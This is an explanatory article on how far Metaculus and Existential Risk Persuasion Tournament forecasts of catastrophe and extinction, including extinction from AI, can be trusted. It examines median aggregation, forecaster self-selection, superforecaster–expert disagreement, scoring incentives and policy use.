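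Multiplying medians can also hide a split among forecasters. Suppose three people answer 10% to each of the three questions in a chain and two people answer 80% to each. The medians multiply to 0.1%, but the two pessimists each put the final probability at 51%, and the average of all five people's products is about 20%.

The forecasts on AI are split in much this way. The middle half of answers runs from 10% to 60% on the headline question, from 10% to 66.6% on Metaculus' question about AI as the cause, and from 13% to 86% on its follow-up about near extinction. Multiplying the medians from those snapshots gives a 4.7% chance of near extinction from AI. Someone at the bottom of all three ranges would put that chance at 0.13%, and someone at the top would put it at 34%. The published figures don't show how many people are near the same end of all three ranges.

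Estimates of climate risk depend heavily on whether one uses the median or the average forecast. On Metaculus's question about near extinction after a climate disaster, the median in October 2024 was 1% and the average 6.6%. With a 30% chance of a catastrophe, the medians for climate give a 0.015% chance of near extinction, while the averages give 0.37%, about 24 times as much. Neither is obviously right, because using the median means ignoring a handful of people who enter 99% as a protest, but also a serious minority with good reasons to worry.

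Mismatched dates matter less. Several follow-up questions are due to resolve before a 25-year decline could finish, so a forecaster who takes the dates literally should enter a lower number. If a catastrophe is equally likely in any year from now to 2100, there is about a one-in-three chance that it falls in the last 25 years. Even if no catastrophe in those years had time to reach a 95% loss, the answer would drop by only about a third.

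### Errors that other sources hide

One active forecaster who distrusts Metaculus' long-range answers also offered the best argument in their favour. Metaculus is unusually public and puts numbers on everything, so its mistakes are easy to find. A source that only calls a risk "serious" can't contradict itself in this way, but its errors may be larger. The forecaster took this argument seriously but did not find it decisive.

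Dickens gives a good example from a 2023 survey of AI experts. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, but 10% for the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI, which is only one of the ways it could happen. Dickens ended up trusting personal estimates more than any of the published forecasts, even while calling those estimates "poorly-thought-out" and "weakly-endorsed". They included a 50% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. One person's estimates are not more accurate just because they have no medians to conflict. Still, the argument that the forecasts' errors are visible shows only that the alternatives may be worse, and gives no reason to believe 2.9% rather than 7.5%.

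### What question groups and conditional pairs can repair

Metaculus has two formats that would help. One, the question group, puts related questions on a single page, which Metaculus says makes conflicting forecasts easier to spot. Administrators can convert existing questions into a group, so they could put all seven causes together. A forecaster who had entered 60% for AI would then see that number while entering 50% for nuclear war.

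But forecasters don't have to answer every question in a group, and Metaculus scores each one separately. It also warns that the group's medians "are not constrained to sum to 100%", even when only one of the outcomes can happen. Grouping the questions would make each forecaster's answers more consistent, but it wouldn't guarantee what the published medians add up to. The seven questions would still need a rule for cases where two catastrophes happen.

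A conditional pair links two existing yes-or-no questions, a parent and a child. Forecasters say how likely the child is if the parent resolves Yes, and how likely it is if the parent resolves No. With the headline question as the parent and near extinction as the child, they would see that the second answer has to be zero, since near extinction requires a catastrophe. Metaculus would still annul whichever half did not apply, and the medians could still clash, as in this invented example:

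| | Catastrophe | Near extinction, given a catastrophe | Near extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Forecaster B | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Forecaster C | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 8% |

Every row is consistent except the last. Multiplying the first two medians gives 25%, three times the forecasters' median probability of near extinction.

Metaculus could avoid this by multiplying each person's answers first and then taking the median of the results, which here is 8%. But this method could only include people who had answered every question in the chain, at most 18 people for natural pandemics.

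## Who answers and whether their record carries over

Metaculus forecasts come only from people who choose to answer. People who worry about catastrophe are more likely to answer questions about it, so the published probability may be higher than a random sample of people, or even of Metaculus users, would give.

Metaculus lists effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others, among its primary focus areas. Many effective altruists prioritize preventing human extinction. The movement overlaps with the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong, a website where people discuss how to reason better and have worried about AI for many years. Metaculus says that individual errors in a crowd generally cancel out, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way".

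jzima gave a similar warning in the background to the extinction question. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, an informal poll gave a median of 19% for human extinction by 2100. As jzima pointed out, people who think extinction is likely are the ones who go to such conferences. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, carries the same caveat about experts who volunteer to answer questions on AI risk.

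A median can withstand some bias in who answers, but enough bias can change it sharply. Suppose 200 of a site's 1,000 users put a risk at 30% and the other 800 put it at 2%. If everyone answers, the median is 2%. If half of the first group but only a tenth of the second answer, there are 100 answers of 30% and 80 of 2%, so the median is 30%.

Nobody seems to have surveyed Metaculus users about their ties to either movement, so the size of the bias is unmeasured. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (Orr, 2025) reports that the site doesn't collect demographic data on its forecasters.

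### Too worried or too poorly read

An active Metaculus user who objected to the site's incentives in 2020 guessed that its forecasters had read more about existential risk than most people, but less than the typical organiser of a local effective altruism group. The user saw no strong reason to expect Metaculus to do better than a group of well-read effective altruists. As evidence that forecasters had put little thought into their estimates, the user said that one not very insightful comment had arguably shifted the community's estimates by about 10%.

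The same user thought that forecasters had too little practice with low probabilities. If 100 unrelated events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none of them will. If each has a 0.1% chance, the chance that none will happen is 90%. A hundred resolved questions are therefore often too few to show whether a forecaster who said 1% should have said 0.1%, and few people have answered that many questions about very unlikely events.

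A member of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, gives Metaculus little weight on AI risk because the site rewards shallow forecasts on many questions. They guessed that fewer than 20% of the people answering Metaculus' AI questions had done as much work as reading Joseph Carlsmith's long report on the danger of power-seeking AI. Samotsvety's forecast was 25% when Metaculus' was 2–2.5%, but the questions differed because Samotsvety asked about AI taking control, which would not necessarily kill nearly everyone.

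These complaints are hard to separate from the one about self-selection. People who finish a long report on AI risk probably found the subject plausible to begin with, so a rule that only the well-read may answer would also favour people who are worried about the risk. It would exclude people who dismiss the risk after ten minutes, even though they may be right.

### Superforecasters and experts

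The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. The organisers advertised for participants in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

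The tournament had four stages, in which participants made their own forecasts and then revised them in teams. They also wrote out their reasoning, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. For questions about the years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's answers. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
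|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9.05% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The XPT defined a catastrophe much as the Ragnarök series does, and it counted any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. Metaculus recently put the chance of a catastrophe at 35%, almost four times the superforecasters' figure, and the chance of extinction at 1%, the same as theirs. If worried people inflate the catastrophe forecast, they have had little visible effect on the extinction forecast. The comparison is rough because the XPT forecasts are about three years older.

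Ties to effective altruism don't fully explain the experts' numbers either. Toby Ord, a philosopher prominent in the movement, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over the century to 2120. The experts' figure for nuclear extinction is more than five times as high, even though extinction is the narrower outcome. People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that people differ in how dangerous they think the world is in general.

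The experts who stayed may also differ from those who left. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas, and that this openness might raise their estimates.

### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views through discussion, so the superforecasters were probably not just unaware of the case for worry. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future,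 and overestimated how worried others were.

The first of those findings has a more charitable explanation, since someone can expect a few quiet years followed by a few dangerous decades without contradicting themselves. Overestimating how worried other people are is a real mistake, but a mistake about other people's views doesn't show that the danger is small.

The failure to persuade also counts against the active user's 2020 guess that good forecasters would come close to the more worried view if they read the arguments very carefully. However, one participant complained of waiting more than a week for replies and having forgotten the details by then, and another wanted calls instead of comment threads.

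The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, later gave 22 people who disagreed about AI much more time to consider the subject. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, Karger estimated that they spent 50 to 100 hours on it. The worried group initially gave about a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.1%. The project's published figures are 20% and 0.12%.

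Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. When the organisers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, the worried group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when things would go wrong. But the organisers had picked people because they disagreed, so the original gap is weak evidence of how common either view is.

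### Which group is biased?

The experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. At least one group must be wrong, but the gap doesn't show which. If the true chance is 0.01% or 20%, both were badly wrong.

People may become AI risk experts because they already fear AI, or studying AI may give them good reasons to fear it. Superforecasters earned their title on questions where dramatic change was rare, which may have taught them either healthy scepticism or a habit that fails when the world changes quickly. Any of these explanations could account for the gap that the XPT found, so knowing how each group was formed doesn't show which group is right.

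Reciprocal scoring seems to favour the lower estimates. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compared the fifth of participants who were best at predicting others' answers with everyone else. Among superforecasters, the top fifth put the chance of AI extinction at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for the others. Among experts, the figures were 0.24% and 3%, though only five experts were in the top fifth.

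Superforecasters did better than experts at this task because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together, so they may just know what their friends think.

### Accuracy over longer ranges

A direct test would compare forecasts made decades ago with what happened. In a 2019 review of long-range forecasting, Luke Muehlhauser explained that this is hard because old forecasts are often too vague to judge, rarely include probabilities, and usually have no simple method to compare them with. The Ragnarök questions avoid the first two problems because they have precise definitions and numerical answers, but they don't solve another problem he raised, which is weak incentives.

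In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav analysed shorter-range records, using about 45,000 forecasts each from Metaculus and PredictionBook, a similar site for hobbyists. The forecasts were made between a day and ten years ahead. When niplav pooled all the forecasts on each site, how far ahead they were made had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). Questions that took longer to resolve received slightly more accurate forecasts. Within a single question, though, forecasts improved as the outcome got closer.

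This can happen if the long questions are easier. Here is an invented example using Brier scores, where lower is better:

| | Early forecasts | Late forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Close election, one year away | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Unlikely invention, five years away | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Forecasts of both events improve over time, but the five-year question scores better throughout. A site with many long-running questions about unlikely inventions could look good at long-range forecasting.

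CharlesD also pointed out that the 45,000 Metaculus data points are snapshots of the community median, which usually barely moves when one more person forecasts, rather than separate judgments. The data also don't show how far ahead people can forecast. niplav's estimates of when Metaculus forecasts become no better than chance ranged from less than a day to about 5 × 10^20 years, depending on the method.

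Another analysis of PredictionBook found that events happened less often than people forecast, especially over long periods. For forecasts made more than five years ahead, the suggested correction was to multiply the probability by 0.86 and subtract 11 percentage points. This turns 50% into 32%, but it doesn't work for small risks because it makes a forecast of 10% negative.

### "No change" wins until it doesn't

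Forecasting catastrophes might also take a different skill from answering short-range questions. The Samotsvety forecaster gave the example of a world with a 2% chance of a large catastrophe each year. On average, one would take 50 years to happen, and until then people who say roughly 0% would have a better record than people who say 2%.

Under Metaculus' Baseline score, a forecaster who understates a risk can stay ahead for years. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year. In a quiet year, a forecaster who honestly enters 2% scores 97.1 and one who enters 0.1% scores 99.9. In a year with a catastrophe, they score −464 and −897. The honest forecaster falls behind by 2.8 points in each quiet year but gains 432 in a catastrophe year, and so scores higher in the long run. But the chance of ten quiet years in a row is 82%, so the worse forecaster will probably be ahead after a decade.

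Another forecaster replied that someone who correctly gives events a 2% chance should fairly quickly outperform someone who always bets against them. That works if there are many unrelated events to forecast. With 100 of them, the chance that at least one happens is 87%. But there are only a few kinds of global catastrophe, and one war or one technology could cause several of them, so the argument doesn't work there.

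### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on them. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

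Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The group medians did better than individuals by about one standard deviation. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports weak evidence that the medians beat the "no change" rule and no evidence that they beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which is also why such a record is a weak basis for judging forecasts of catastrophe.

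Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three language model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
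| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Faster AI progress than expected explains all four results, so together they provide closer to one or two questions' worth of evidence. If they were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. They are also evidence about how fast AI improves, and someone could be right about that and wrong about whether AI will kill people.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So a general tendency to expect too little change can't explain all the errors.

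Most important for Metaculus, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate ones. More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists by then. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

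### What weighting by track record can fix

Giving more weight to people with good records would reduce the influence of careless users. On PredictionBook, users who had made only one forecast had an average Brier score of 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Those with more than 100 forecasts averaged 0.153. Weighting would also reduce the influence of people who enter 0.1% as a joke, if they are equally careless on other questions.

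Selecting forecasters by accuracy would do little about a bias that accurate and inaccurate forecasters share. If accuracy is unrelated to estimates of risk, as in the XPT so far, removing the least accurate half of the forecasters doesn't change the median on average, but makes it noisier. Groups with good short-term records can also disagree widely, as Samotsvety and the XPT superforecasters do on AI.

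The record would also need to come from relevant questions. Metaculus analysed 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and found a Brier score of 0.207 (lower is better). A critic had earlier found 0.237 on a smaller set of AI questions, compared with 0.126 across all subjects. The AI questions may have been harder, but a user's excellent record on elections is still little evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

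### Should governments use these numbers?

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments shouldn't base AI policy on estimates of extinction risk. Probabilities can come from past frequencies, as with car accidents, or from a well-tested theory, as with an asteroid's path. Estimates of extinction from AI have neither basis, so they rest on personal judgment, and nobody can measure a person's skill at judging events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, which a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide.

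Scoring barely penalizes forecasters who exaggerate small risks. Someone who enters 1% for an event with a true chance of 0.01% overstates the risk a hundredfold but loses only about 1.4 Baseline points on average. The answer format also affects estimates. In a public survey connected with the XPT, people gave estimates of extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters but had no test of this to cite.

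Karger concedes in the interview that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that both XPT groups may be wrong. The argument for publishing the numbers anyway is that politicians who debate these risks already rely on unstated forecasts, and explicit probabilities let people say where they disagree. Karger compares the numbers to surveys of expected inflation, which have run since the 1960s, although researchers can check those surveys against actual inflation every year.

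Another reply is that decisions may not depend on the exact number. The XPT organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, between risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, though their estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold. This is a good answer for a charity dividing a fixed budget, but less helpful to a government deciding whether to act at all.

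Suppose a regulation costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI. If only the 8 billion people alive today are counted, it would cost about $42,000 per expected life saved at the experts' estimate of 3%, and about $330,000 at the superforecasters' 0.38%. Many governments would accept either price. Hadshar also lists another author's estimate of 0.0005%, which would raise the price to $250 million per life. The XPT disagreement therefore wouldn't change this decision, but the wider uncertainty that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would. The calculation also assumes that somebody knows how much the regulation would reduce the risk.

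In 2026 the institute's chief executive defended its work, arguing that people already choose careers and make policy based on strong claims about AI, so somebody should record what different groups expect and check who turns out to be right. The chief executive acknowledged that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and that forecasts were most useful alongside detailed research that explained the reasoning. The chief executive also said that the institute had influenced AI companies and government agencies, but that most of the details were confidential. Such influence would not be evidence that a forecast for 2100 is accurate.
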